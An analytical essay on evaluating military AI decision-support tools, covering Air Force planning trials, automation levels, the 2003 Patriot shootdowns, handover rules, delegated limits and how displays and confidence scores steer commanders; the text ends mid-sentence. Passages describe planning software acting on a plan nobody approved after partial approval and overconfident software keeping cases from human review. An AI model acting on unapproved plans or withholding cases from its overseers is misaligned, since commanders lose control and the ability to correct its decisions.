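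In this trial, unlike the two earlier ones, the machine had a much lower error rate than the people it was compared with. Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The crews had trained mostly for air operations, but the organisers gave them an hour to solve problems that also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. One junior participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. The organisers deliberately kept the crews under stress.

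The 48 percent figure therefore comes from people doing an unfamiliar job in a hurry, as they might well have to in a war. In DASH 2, Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems, and that this was a reason to want software that suggests them. DASH 3 is encouraging for a crew in that position, but it doesn't show how the software would compare with specialists working on a problem they know.

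The data put the crews at a further disadvantage. Real figures for missiles and jammers are classified, so the organisers used unclassified approximations, and officers who had memorised the real figures could no longer rely on them. Crews and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included the commander's intent and spreadsheets of each weapon's chance of success. The humans often forgot or misremembered it under pressure. "The computer does not forget," Ohlund said. Some of the gap may therefore reflect memory rather than planning skill, and a searchable table of the same figures might have narrowed it at little expense.

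The company whose tool scored 97 percent had prepared that briefing with unusual care, making all the data consistent, adjusting the spreadsheets and converting the written passages into a form its software could use. That is a legitimate way to build a good tool, but in an operation the intent, the weapons and the weather keep changing, and somebody has to repeat the work each time. The score shows what the tool can do with clean data, but is little guide to how it would perform in a headquarters where the fuel figure is a day old.

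The comparison is also between the best of several tools and human crews in general, and choosing the winner afterwards inflates its score. If seven equally good tools each had an 80 percent chance of producing a viable COA, and evaluators graded 30 COAs from each, the highest score would usually be close to 90 percent by luck alone. Luck on that scale can't explain the gap between 48 and 97 percent, so unless the evaluators graded only a handful of COAs, the best tool did beat the crews at this task. But a buyer would also want to know the average score across all the tools and the winner's score on new problems.

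DASH 3 also doesn't show that the infrared error has gone away. Finney described weather as a key focus of the trial in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*. However, Henley reports that the simulation couldn't fully include weather, so staff added it by hand, announcing that an airfield had closed or that flights were late. Such an announcement tests whether a crew and its software can plan around a closed airfield, but not whether the software takes into account that cloud can blind a sensor.

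Generating courses of action is one of the 13 battle-management steps. Ohlund said that none of the companies' tools was ready for planning staffs to use. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant who was sceptical at first, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. Such outputs are useful to a crew that has time to complete them.

### Trials in 2026

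In its May 2026 MASH trial, the Air Force linked the three kinds of tool. Software from one company identified possible actions, software from a second matched assets to them, and software from a third built the COAs. A program from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. Linking the tools is closer to real use, but it also lets errors accumulate. If each tool is right 90 percent of the time, their errors are unrelated, and no later tool corrects an earlier one, the whole chain is right about 73 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

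Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and that it could now do five or six in that time. The team had also had a week's practice. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley quotes Elizabeth Frost, the laboratory's lead for the trial, who saw a "remarkable increase" in the volume and quality of COAs in the second week and credited the developers' quick response to feedback. Ohlund was more guarded in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, saying that the analysis was still under way and that early trends showed much faster decisions. Neither article gives a share of viable COAs to compare with the 97 percent.

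A Space Force officer led the crew in the July 2026 trial, and the rules of engagement, which state when a force may use its weapons, changed during the scenario. Software measured the process in each run, with and without the companies' tools, and immediately showed crews and developers the results. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no figures for speed or viability. Ohlund said the trials were moving toward ambiguous problems in which crews must weigh trade-offs and "there is no perfect answer." On such problems, nearly every serious option may be viable, in which case the share of viable options would no longer distinguish good planning from bad.

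### A supplier's 36 percent

Scale AI's claim that Thunderforge makes planning 36 percent faster is harder to assess than any of the Air Force's figures. The claim covers only mission analysis. *Media Monitor* reports that the faster teams' output in that step was as good as or better than that of control groups. If mission analysis takes three hours of a ten-hour planning process, cutting it by 36 percent saves about 65 minutes, or 11 percent of the total.

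*Media Monitor* attributes the result to independent testing by "a leading defense research organization" but doesn't name it. Without the organisation's name, the number of teams or the grading method, readers can't check the vendor's figure. The use of control groups is a good sign, but matching their quality means little if their work was poor, and *Media Monitor* gives no scores for them.

In an independent comparison published in Small Wars Journal, fourteen students did a mission analysis by hand while two others built AI agents for the job on the Army's Vantage platform. If two people with agents can do the work of fourteen, the labour saving is far larger than 36 percent. But there was only one team on each side, so the effect of the software can't be separated from the ability of the two students who built the agents. The comparison also can't confirm a figure for Thunderforge, which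 is a different product.

### Better options and a worse decision

Published results mostly cover how quickly systems generate options and what share of those options are viable. Decision quality is a separate measure, which depends on how well the option the commander picks serves the intent, compared with what the commander would otherwise have done.

Suppose an evaluator could work out how much medicine each plan in the earthquake case would deliver over five days. The figures below are invented.

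| | Staff alone | Staff with software |
|---|---|---|
| Time to generate COAs | 20 minutes | 1 minute |
| COAs generated | 4 | 10 |
| Viable COAs | 2 (50%) | 9 (90%) |
| Delivered by the best viable COA | 90 tonnes | 100 tonnes |
| Delivered by the COA the commander chose | 90 tonnes | 80 tonnes |

Without software, the commander compares two workable plans and takes the better one. With software, the commander gets ten plans ranked by flying time and approves the top one. That plan crowds the coastal airfield, where the ground crews can't refuel so many aircraft quickly. The 100-tonne plan, which is better than any the staff found, is sixth. The software produces its list twenty times faster than the staff, and a larger share of its plans is viable, but ten tonnes less medicine gets through than with the staff's plan.

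Speed could still make the software worth having. If the eighteen aircraft have only fifteen minutes of fuel left, a plan that takes twenty minutes to write comes too late, and the 80-tonne plan is far better than none. If they have three hours of fuel, saving nineteen minutes gains almost nothing unless the commander uses them to examine the list.

How much a higher share of viable COAs helps depends on whether the commander can recognise a bad one. If a crew offers three COAs, each with a 48 percent chance of being viable, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that at least one is viable is 1 − 0.52³, or 86 percent. A commander who can reliably spot the flawed ones will have a workable plan 86 percent of the time, while one who can't, and in effect picks at random, will have one 48 percent of the time. Replacing the crew's list with one that is 97 percent viable raises the first commander's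 chance by at most 14 percentage points and the second's by 49, so the software helps most when the commander is least able to check its plans.

### Measuring the decision

To find out whether software improves decisions, evaluators would have to test the option the commander chose. They could play it out many times, against varied enemies and in conditions new to the planning software, and compare the average result with that of plans similar crews chose unaided. A single run isn't enough because a bad plan can get lucky. DARPA's RAID experiments came closer to this than DASH has, because they scored how the battles went, but neither has tested the commanders' judgement.

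Each crew would need to work both with and without the software, with half of the crews starting with it, and should have the same cleaned and searchable data each time. Judges shouldn't know which plans came from a machine. The results should cover every tool, including the worst. Timing should continue until the commander signs an order, to include the time spent checking. Some of the necessary data may already exist, as Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* that researchers recorded the crews' performance and workload during DASH 2.

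Evaluators should also compare the chosen option with the best one on the list. In the invented case, the difference is 20 tonnes with the software and zero without it, so improving the list further would address the wrong problem. To test the commander's checking more directly, evaluators could plant an error in an otherwise sound list, such as an infrared weapon used under cloud, and count how many crews approve it.

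When a problem has no perfect answer, evaluators need another standard, because two good commanders may reasonably choose differently. Each commander could write down beforehand which risks are acceptable and what matters most, and evaluators could judge the choice against that statement. A commander who wrote that all eighteen aircraft must return undamaged, and then approved a plan likely to lose two of them, chose badly even if the plan delivered the most medicine.

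## Where the human decision sits, and when the system should hand a case over

A commander who picks one plan from a ranked list makes only the last of several choices. Dividing the work into stages helps show who made the others. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) uses four stages, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree.

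| Stage | What an AI-DSS does in the airfield case | What is left for people |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Collects satellite images, fuel figures and weather reports | Inspecting the runway, telephoning the civil airport |
| Analysing it | Works out that the coastal tanks will run dry on the second day | Doubting the fuel figure |
| Choosing | Generates assignments, discards most of them and ranks the rest | Picking from the list |
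| Acting | Sends the diversion messages once somebody approves | Approving, and flying the aircraft |

The scheme has a ten-step scale for the choosing stage. On the first step, the person gets no help. On the second, the machine lists every option, on the third it narrows the list to a few, and on the fourth it suggests one. On the fifth, it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and on the sixth it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before acting. On the tenth, it acts and ignores people altogether.

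A system can therefore score low on acting and high on everything before it. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) rates THAAD, the US Army's system for intercepting ballistic missiles, relatively high on gathering information, analysing it and choosing an action, but low on acting, because a human controls whether the system fires. An AI-DSS that shows a commander three plans and waits for a decision has much the same profile.

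In the airfield case, software that starts with 387 million possible assignments and displays three has eliminated the rest before the commander looks at the screen. Most of those were absurd and not worth the commander's time. But the same step can also remove the plan this commander would have preferred, perhaps because it was slower and safer, even if the commander still makes the final decision.

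The scheme describes who does what better than it predicts how well they will do it. Human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agree with an earlier critic that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Still, there is some experimental support for the scheme's prediction that a wrong recommendation does more harm than imperfect information.

### Imperfect facts and imperfect advice

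Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) tested this in a simulated command task. Participants saw a map with enemy units, friendly battalions, artillery and a headquarters. They had to identify the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to engage it, with one of four kinds of help:

- An information aid listed possible pairings of enemy and friendly units, with facts such as the distance between them, and left the comparison to the participant.
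- A low-level decision aid listed every pairing in order of priority.
- A medium-level decision aid showed the top three.
- A high-level decision aid showed only the best one.

The decision aids gave correct recommendations either 80 percent or 60 percent of the time. When the advice was right, people chose more accurately with the decision aids than with the information aid, and the more the aid narrowed the choice, the more it helped. Correct advice also made them significantly faster. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three decision aids but not with the information aid.

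Showing people a full ranked list of options did not protect them from bad advice, so displaying more options may not be enough to preserve a commander's judgement. Bad advice did more harm when the aid was 80 percent reliable than when it was 60 percent reliable. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo suggest that people rely more on an aid that rarely fails, so they are less prepared when it does. They also argue that someone with an information aid still has to work out what each option is worth, while someone with a decision aid may stop looking for alternatives.

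They conclude from this that designers can automate information work heavily but should automate decision work only moderately unless the advice is almost perfectly reliable. An earlier experiment by Crocoll and Coury (1990), in which people identified and engaged aircraft, supports this conclusion. This independent evidence is useful because Parasuraman contributed to the scheme, the 2007 experiment and this interpretation of it.

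The conclusion doesn't always follow, because an aid that does more harm when it is wrong may still do more good overall. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people with a decision aid choose correctly 95 percent of the time when its advice is right and 40 percent when it is wrong, and that the figures for an information aid are 85 and 80 percent. If both aids are right 80 percent of the time, people choose correctly in 84 percent of cases with either one. If both are right 95 percent of the time, people choose correctly in 92 percent of cases with the decision aid and 85 percent with the information aid. If both are right only 60 percent of the time, the figures are 73 and 83 percent. A staff that doesn't know how reliable its software currently is can't tell which kind of aid to use.

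### Approval and veto in the airfield case

The fifth and sixth steps of the scale correspond to a human in the loop and a human on the loop. Suppose the software proposes at 14:00 to send ten aircraft to the civil airport and eight to the coast. If the commander only has a veto, the messages go out at 14:05 unless the commander stops them.

Requiring the commander's approval can be dangerous, because nothing happens until the commander responds. An aircraft can't circle forever, and after an hour or two inaction may be the most dangerous option. The software also can't determine why the commander hasn't responded. The commander may have read the plan and agreed, or may be asleep, or the link may have failed.

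In a third arrangement, the commander can choose a default beforehand for its safety, regardless of what the software ranks first. The inland strip has room and fuel for all eighteen aircraft, so an order could send any aircraft there if it reaches its last safe margin of fuel and nobody has answered. Flights would take longer and less medicine would arrive, but no aircraft would run out of fuel while waiting for a decision.

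Partial approval causes more trouble than silence. Suppose ten of the aircraft are jets and eight are slower turboprops, with the flying times given earlier. The proposed plan puts the jets at the civil airport and the turboprops at the coast. The commander distrusts the coastal runway, so he approves the plan for the jets and rejects it for the turboprops. The turboprops must then go inland, where each needs 108 minutes to reach the relief area. If every aircraft makes one trip, the flying time totals 1,264 minutes.

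If the coast had been excluded from the start, the software would have put all eight turboprops and two jets at the civil airport and sent the other eight jets inland, for a total of 1,184 minutes. The approved half of the original plan made sense only in combination with the rejected half. The software should therefore treat partial approval as a new constraint, recalculate the whole plan and resubmit it to the commander. If it fills the gap and sends the messages without telling the commander, it carries out a plan that nobody has approved.

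With a veto, someone must also decide in advance what an objection covers. If it stops the whole plan, ten aircraft with a good destination keep circling because of a doubt about the other eight. If it stops only the coastal part, the jets leave for the civil airport at 14:05, while the commander is still considering whether they should.

The commander approves the original plan at 14:02, and at 14:10 an aftershock hits the coast. The approved plan assumed an intact runway. The software would be wrong to continue with a plan that has lost its basis, or to replan by itself and treat the new plan as approved. An approval can prevent both errors if it states its conditions, such as being valid only until 14:30 and only while the coastal runway is open. When a condition fails, the software stops any unsent messages, alerts the aircraft already on their way and returns the case to the commander.

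A veto depends even more on noticing the change. If the software issues a revised plan every three minutes, each with its own five-minute countdown, the commander may still be reading the first plan when the third appears. People also miss changes on busy maps. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, cite an experiment by Durlach on a command display. Participants detected 79 percent of changes in the position of map symbols, but only 37 percent when something else happened at the same moment, such as a window closing.

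### Patriot in 2003

Operators of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system must approve a shot in semi-automatic mode but can only veto it in automatic mode. The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among aircraft, where objects are much easier to misidentify. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot on and off since the late 1970s, recalls in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that he warned about this in an unpublished 1992 paper.

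In the early hours of 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a returning British Tornado, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the aircraft's path as it began its descent met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Those criteria covered missiles worldwide, not only those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado didn't answer the battery's encrypted identification signal, probably because of a power fault that the cockpit didn't show. The battery had no codes loaded for a second, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used.

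The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and their screen showed almost nothing that would give them grounds to disagree with the system. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and they decided to fire, within their rules of engagement. The British inquiry thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

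Commanders responded by putting the launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until somebody made a launcher ready, which in effect added an approval step. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," but according to Hawley meant only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. While searching for the false target, the missile homed in on a US Navy F/A-18. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counts three aircrew lost in the two incidents.

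An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director. Hawley thinks the reprimand was undeserved and attributes it to hindsight. The design certainly made the mistake more likely, because the action that released the missile looked like a preparatory step. Planning software can lead to the same kind of mistake, so clicking "prepare diversion" should not send the pilots an order to turn.

Patriot's apparent reliability depends on whether its errors are measured against flights or engagements. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so two wrongful shots come to roughly one per 20,000 flights, though many flights never came near a battery. The record is far worse when measured against engagements. Patriot engaged nine Iraqi missiles, eight successfully and the ninth probably so, and two friendly aircraft. That is a friendly-fire rate of 18 percent, and the U.S. Army Research Laboratory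 gives the same figure. The system's automation was suited to a heavy missile attack, but it was operating among many friendly aircraft.

The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more oversight and control. The Air Force had already gone further and stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to ask first. He thinks automation is necessary when many missiles come at once, but he distrusts the official requirement for "positive human control", which in his experience can mean little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station."

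Commanders are mostly better placed in planning than in air defence. The Patriot crew had to answer one yes-or-no question about one object within a minute, and waiting might have killed them. A commander with three hours of fuel can telephone the coast, ask for another plan or recall an aircraft after it turns. But planning mistakes are harder to learn from. The destruction of a Tornado led to inquiries in two countries. If a commander approves an 80-tonne plan when a 100-tonne plan was sixth on the list, nobody investigates because there is no crash.

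### When to hand a case over

If people can't analyse everything properly, the system should choose the cases that most need them. Suppose the software must judge whether the coastal runway is safe to land on. Let L be the loss from a wrong answer, pₘ the machine's chance of being right, pₕ the human's chance after a full analysis, and c the cost of asking, which includes the delay. The machine should hand the case over when

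(1 − pₘ)L > (1 − pₕ)L + c

The left side is the expected loss if the machine decides, and the right side is the expected loss from the human's errors plus the loss from asking. In one example, an error carries a loss of 100, the machine's accuracy is 0.92, the human's is 0.95, and asking adds a loss of 2.

| | Machine decides | Human decides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| True machine accuracy, 0.92 | 0.08 × 100 = 8 | 0.05 × 100 + 2 = 7 | Hand over |
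| Machine's own estimate, 0.97 | 0.03 × 100 = 3 | 0.05 × 100 + 2 = 7 | Keep the case |

The machine that wrongly estimates its accuracy at 0.97 calculates a loss of 3 and keeps the case, although the true loss is still 8. A smaller error would have the same effect, since with these figures any estimate above 0.93 stops the machine from handing the case to a human.

This is the rule's main weakness, because a machine's estimates of its own accuracy tend to be wrong on the cases that most need a person. The runway classifier described earlier had no label for an earthquake crack and gave "intact" a high score. The same gap in its training caused both the wrong answer and the high score, so the rule would have left the case with the machine.

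An average accuracy can hide the same problem. Suppose a classifier is right 99 percent of the time on ordinary runways, which make up nine cases in ten, and 79 percent of the time on damaged ones. Its overall accuracy is 97 percent. If it decides every case, the average loss is 3. If it hands over only the damaged runways, and a human judges those correctly 90 percent of the time, the average loss falls to 2.1. But somebody other than the classifier has to recognise that a runway may be damaged.

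For that reason, some triggers for a handover should not depend on the machine's confidence. The software can flag a case because a record is blank, two sources disagree, or an earthquake has struck since the last inspection. The staff can also take a random sample of the cases the machine kept and analyse them from scratch. If the machine's accuracy were really 0.97, a sample of 100 would contain eight or more errors only about 1 percent of the time. Eight errors would therefore be good grounds for lowering the estimate, provided the staff can find out the right answers, which they often can't in war.

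The human accuracy figure of 0.95 needs the same suspicion, because it assumes a full analysis starting from the photographs and reports. If the software hands over the case with its own answer attached and the officer simply agrees, the human's accuracy is also 0.92. The cost is then 8 + 2 = 10, which is worse than not asking. Given what Rovira and her colleagues found, the system should hand over the facts and withhold its recommendation until the officer has reached a view.

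Rearranging the formula shows that asking is worthwhile only when pₕ − pₘ exceeds c/L. With an accuracy gap of 0.03 and c = 2, the loss L must be greater than about 67. Decisions where a mistake would do less harm than that can be left to the machine. If the machine is more accurate than the human, no loss is large enough to justify asking on these grounds. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives a real example. Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably than they do. The comparison works for a launch, where everyone agrees on what a good result is. A commander deciding how much risk to accept isn't trying to match a known right answer, so pₘ has no clear meaning and the rule doesn't settle who should decide.

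The system can also take over work from a person. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser had people supervise an uncrewed aircraft and a ground vehicle in a simulation, and measured how well they noticed changes on a map. When a participant's score fell below a threshold, the software took over identifying targets. People noticed more changes and reported less workload with this arrangement than with automation that was always on, and both were better than working unaided. This is a sensible way to relieve someone who is overloaded, but it gives the software more to do when its supervisor has the least attention to spare for checking it.

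### Deciding in advance

A commander who won't have time to judge each case can decide beforehand which ones the software may handle. White (2026), of the US Army War College, expects a commander's main task to become setting these conditions before the fight rather than making choices during it. He thinks commanders should require near-certainty from the software in an ambiguous crisis, accept less certainty in fast defensive fighting, and make restraint the default when there is uncertainty.

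Restraint is a good default for weapons, but circling aircraft need to land somewhere safe. Confidence thresholds are more doubtful because they rely on the system's own confidence score, which was wrong in the handover example. A system that is right 92 percent of the time but reports 97 percent confidence passes a threshold of 95 percent. White partly addresses this by calling for teams that try to fool the software before an enemy does. CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which their forces may use a decision aid, all of which people can check without trusting its score.

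Written limits work best when they refer to facts that somebody can observe. "Divert aircraft when prudent" delegates the judgement itself. For the airfield case, an order might instead contain these terms:

- **Permitted action:** The software may divert up to four aircraft in total, to the civil airport or the inland strip, without asking. It may not use the coast.
- **Trigger:** The aircraft has less than 45 minutes of fuel and no confirmed place to land.
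- **Evidence:** A person at the receiving airfield has confirmed the runway and a free parking place within the past hour.
- **Handover:** If a record is missing or two sources disagree, the case goes to the duty officer.
- **No answer:** An aircraft that reaches its last safe margin of fuel goes inland, even if the software has already diverted four.
- **Expiry:** The permission ends at 18:00 or at the next aftershock, whichever comes first.

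Without the words "in total", the software could divert all eighteen aircraft one at a time, each within its limits, and by evening the relief operation would have moved to different airfields though nobody had decided to move it. The expiry matters because the commander who signed the order was thinking about one afternoon. Without an end date, the order may still be in force a week later under an officer who has never read it.

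Parking and refuelling suit this treatment because the commander's wishes about them are stable and most mistakes are reversible. Decisions to use force suit it much less, and the law imposes additional duties on them. New trade-offs don't suit it at all. Suppose that bad weather on the third day leaves only one route for delivering medicines, and two aircraft will probably be lost on it. The commander's intent was to make daily deliveries and keep eighteen aircraft undamaged, but now both aims can't be met. Unless the commander foresaw that conflict and wrote down which aim takes priority, the software has no authority to resolve it and must refer the decision to the commander.

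## How the display steers the choice

When the software refers a decision to a commander, it shows the options on a screen. Whoever designed that screen chose how many options it shows, which one comes first, which details disappear when the map zooms out, and whether waiting is one of the options. The commander can reject everything on the screen, but most people choose from what they can see.

CSET notes that users of an AI decision-support system can build their own displays. A watch officer, rather than a professional designer, may have made the screen the night before, and nobody may have tested how people choose from it.

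### Options that never appear

Staffs steered their superiors with lists of options long before they had software. *Why did the Pentagon ever give Trump the option of killing Soleimani?* (2020), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, discusses a famous case. Before President Trump chose to kill the Iranian general, policymakers had included the killing among several choices, according to news reports, perhaps hoping that such a dramatic measure would push him toward a middle course.

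Software usually leaves options out because its formula cannot express them. In the airfield formula, every variable assigns an aircraft to a field, so no solution can include inspecting the coastal runway first. Suppose the runway has an 80 percent chance of being intact, and inspecting it delays the flights enough to lose three tonnes of medicine. The tonnages are invented.

| Option | Delivered if the runway is intact | Delivered if it is cracked | Average |
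|---|---|---|---|
| Use the coast now | 100 tonnes | 20 tonnes | 84 tonnes |
| Go inland now | 75 tonnes | 75 tonnes | 75 tonnes |
| Inspect, then choose | 97 tonnes | 72 tonnes | 92 tonnes |

If the display offers only the two airfields, a sensible commander will choose the coast, even though the best option isn't listed. For the same reason, the list should include "wait" and "do nothing", each with a time limit and a consequence. For example, a commander can weigh "Keep circling until 14:30, then send the first four aircraft inland" against the other options.

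The way a display groups plans also affects how much choice there seems to be. Ten plans that all depend on the coast road look like a wide choice when listed in separate rows, but a narrow one when grouped under the heading "needs the coast road". *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025), which tested software that produces alternatives during a ground battle, lists the best way to group results for the decision-maker among its open questions.

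### Thirty pilots and four storms

The classic evidence on early suggestions comes from airline cockpits. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots four problems in which weather blocked the planned route. Ten pilots used each version of a planning program:

- With the sketching version, pilots drew routes on a map, and the computer worked out the altitudes, fuel and arrival time.
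- With the on-request version, they could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them.
- The automatic version had all those tools, and a computer-generated route was on the screen from the start.

| Pilots out of ten | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: worked out routes on both sides of the storm | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 1: chose the computer's route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
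| Case 3: worked out routes in more than one direction | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Case 3: chose the computer's poor route | 1 | 3 | 4 |

In the first case, the computer's route was reasonable but passed close to the storm. Pilots who sketched their own routes had to build them one leg at a time, so they zoomed in on the point where the aircraft would turn back toward its destination. There they saw how little room the route left if the forecast was wrong, and six of the ten chose a wider path. Nearly all the pilots with a computer-generated route viewed it on the national map, where it seemed fine. Layton and colleagues hadn't predicted this difference, and they admit that as designers they, like those pilots, had overlooked the uncertainty in the weather.

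The third case tested whether pilots would accept a poor suggestion. The program treated forecasts as certain, so it proposed an eastern route between two severe storms that could merge. Four of the ten pilots who saw this suggestion from the start chose that route, compared with one of the ten who sketched their own routes. If the display made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still arise by chance about 15 percent of the time, so these numbers alone are weak evidence that the suggestion swayed the pilots.

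The pilots who received the automatic suggestion explored more directions than anyone else, so they weren't blindly obeying the computer. Several worked out the western alternative, rejected it because of moderate turbulence near the end, and then went back to the eastern route without examining it as strictly. One said afterwards that he preferred the western route to the one he had picked. The suggestion worked as a default that pilots returned to when they found a flaw in the alternative.

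Sketching also had drawbacks. In the second case, four of the ten sketchers went south around a storm, which took about eight minutes longer and used 3 percent more fuel. Some hadn't looked at the winds. In the third case, one sketcher chose a route that burned 24 percent more fuel than the sensible western one. The fourth case had fewer plausible routes, and the version of the program made no clear difference.

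*Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) reports on 27 dispatchers and 30 pilots. Dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground, are closer to a military staff than pilots are. An early recommendation influenced how people assessed the situation and evaluated the alternatives. This is a form of anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first information one receives.

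These results apply best to a commander who has little time and sees one suggested plan before looking at the facts. Military planning software can treat a day-old fuel figure as current, just as this program treated a forecast as certain. Experience may not help much. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, and Layton and colleagues found no apparent link between experience and performance. But each pilot worked alone in a three-hour session, half of it training. A military staff has more people to notice a bad route, provided they don't all start from the same screen. An enemy, unlike a storm, may also try to mislead the staff.

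### An alternate airport that filled up

A recent experiment with a different design supports the same conclusion. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) put 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator with a tablet that compared airports for an emergency landing. In one scenario, Hamburg closed about an hour before arrival. Hanover, the usual alternate, was the system's top recommendation, but the system did not account for traffic, and other flights bound for Hamburg would head to Hanover too.

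| Display (eight pilots each) | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Table of facts about each airport | 1 |
| Table with recommendations | 6 |
| Table with warning colours, available before the emergency | 4 |
| Warning colours before the emergency, recommendations during it | 3 |

Only the difference between six and one was statistically significant. The result is still striking because the researchers had told every pilot that the AI used only what was in the table. The two pilots in the recommendation group who thought of traffic had both set the recommendations aside and reasoned for themselves.

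Colour influenced pilots even without a recommendation. The system marked slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin, a good option. Pilots with the plain table dismissed the wet runways in a few words or didn't mention them. Many pilots who saw the red markings found them hard to ignore, even though they judged the runways safe.

The order in which options are listed matters most when time is short. In another scenario, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, and pilots tended to examine only the top row of the table. All but one of the pilots with AI chose Casablanca, the nearest airport. The AI probably made no difference, since seven of the eight pilots without it also chose Casablanca. But four other pilots, who had discussed the scenario beforehand without time pressure, had preferred Faro or a return to Tenerife.

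Anchoring can also be measured. Suppose an officer thinks the coastal fuel will last two days, the software then shows four, and the officer settles on three. If I is the initial estimate, A the advice and F the final answer, the weight of the advice is

(F − I) / (A − I) = (3 − 2) / (4 − 2) = 0.5

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then two weeks later with an AI's estimate shown. In their statistical model, the AI's estimate counted for nearly as much as the expert's own earlier one, and for more under time pressure. Such reliance can be reasonable, since it is sensible to give independent advice of similar quality half the weight, and the AI improved the experts' accuracy overall. But if a military display shows the advice first, the officer may never form an initial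 estimate, and then nobody can tell how much the advice changed the decision.

### What "90% confident" should mean

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 90 of every 100 recommendations marked 90% should turn out right, and the same should hold at every other level of confidence. Evaluators check this by grouping past outputs by stated confidence and counting how many in each group were correct. Each group needs many cases because chance can distort the results of a small sample. Out of 100 outputs marked 90%, a perfectly calibrated system will usually get between 84 and 96 right. Out of ten, it will get eight or fewer right about a quarter of the time.

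Calibration also holds only for conditions like those in which it was checked. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021) describes an experimental target-recognition program that performed well in perfect conditions. After a subtle change, it was right only about 25 percent of the time while reporting 90 percent confidence.

A calibrated probability can still be useless. If nine in ten runways in a region are intact, a program that gives every runway a 90 percent chance of being intact is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't distinguish intact runways from cracked ones.

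The display must also state which event a percentage refers to. "Runway intact, 95%" refers only to what a photograph shows. The coastal plan also needs the road to stay open and the fuel figure to be right. If those have chances of 80 and 90 percent and the three are independent, all three conditions hold only 68 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9). Even that percentage doesn't establish whether the coast is the better choice. A commander who can't risk losing an aircraft might prefer a plan that delivers less but nearly always works, however well the system recognises runways.

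Confidence in a whole plan is much harder to check than confidence in an image label. A force carries out one plan and usually changes it along the way, so it never learns how the rejected plans would have done. As a result, a 90% confidence that one course of action is the best can hardly ever be checked. A narrower forecast, such as a 90% chance that at least 15 tonnes will arrive tomorrow, can be checked the next evening.

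Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which showing a system's confidence scores helped people decide when to rely on it, provided the scores were well calibrated. For plans, a range may be better than a single score. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a US Army prototype that would simulate small-unit plans and show the predicted outcomes as a range, depending on factors such as the enemy's route and strength. Corbett reports that the Army's command systems still lack an effective way to display uncertainty. A study of how much time and mental effort his tool would demand of leaders is still only planned. The lack of an effective display will matter more if, as *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026) predicts, commanders spend less time assembling information and more time judging uncertainty.

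### Explanations that persuade

A good explanation shows what a plan depends on. A commander can check an explanation like "coast chosen because flights are shortest; assumes fuel arrives by road every day", but "coast chosen because it scores highest" leaves nothing to check. The pilots in Zhang's experiment mostly wanted the first kind. Seventeen of the 32 asked about what the system took into account, such as whether the fuel figure included reserves, while only three asked why it had made a particular recommendation.

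But an explanation can also make a weak case look sufficient. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present among 16 words. Some had no help, while others had a simulated AI that was right 70 percent of the time, with its output displayed in one of four ways.

Benk and Miller separated people's ability to tell true themes from false ones from the amount of evidence they required before saying yes. They measured that threshold as

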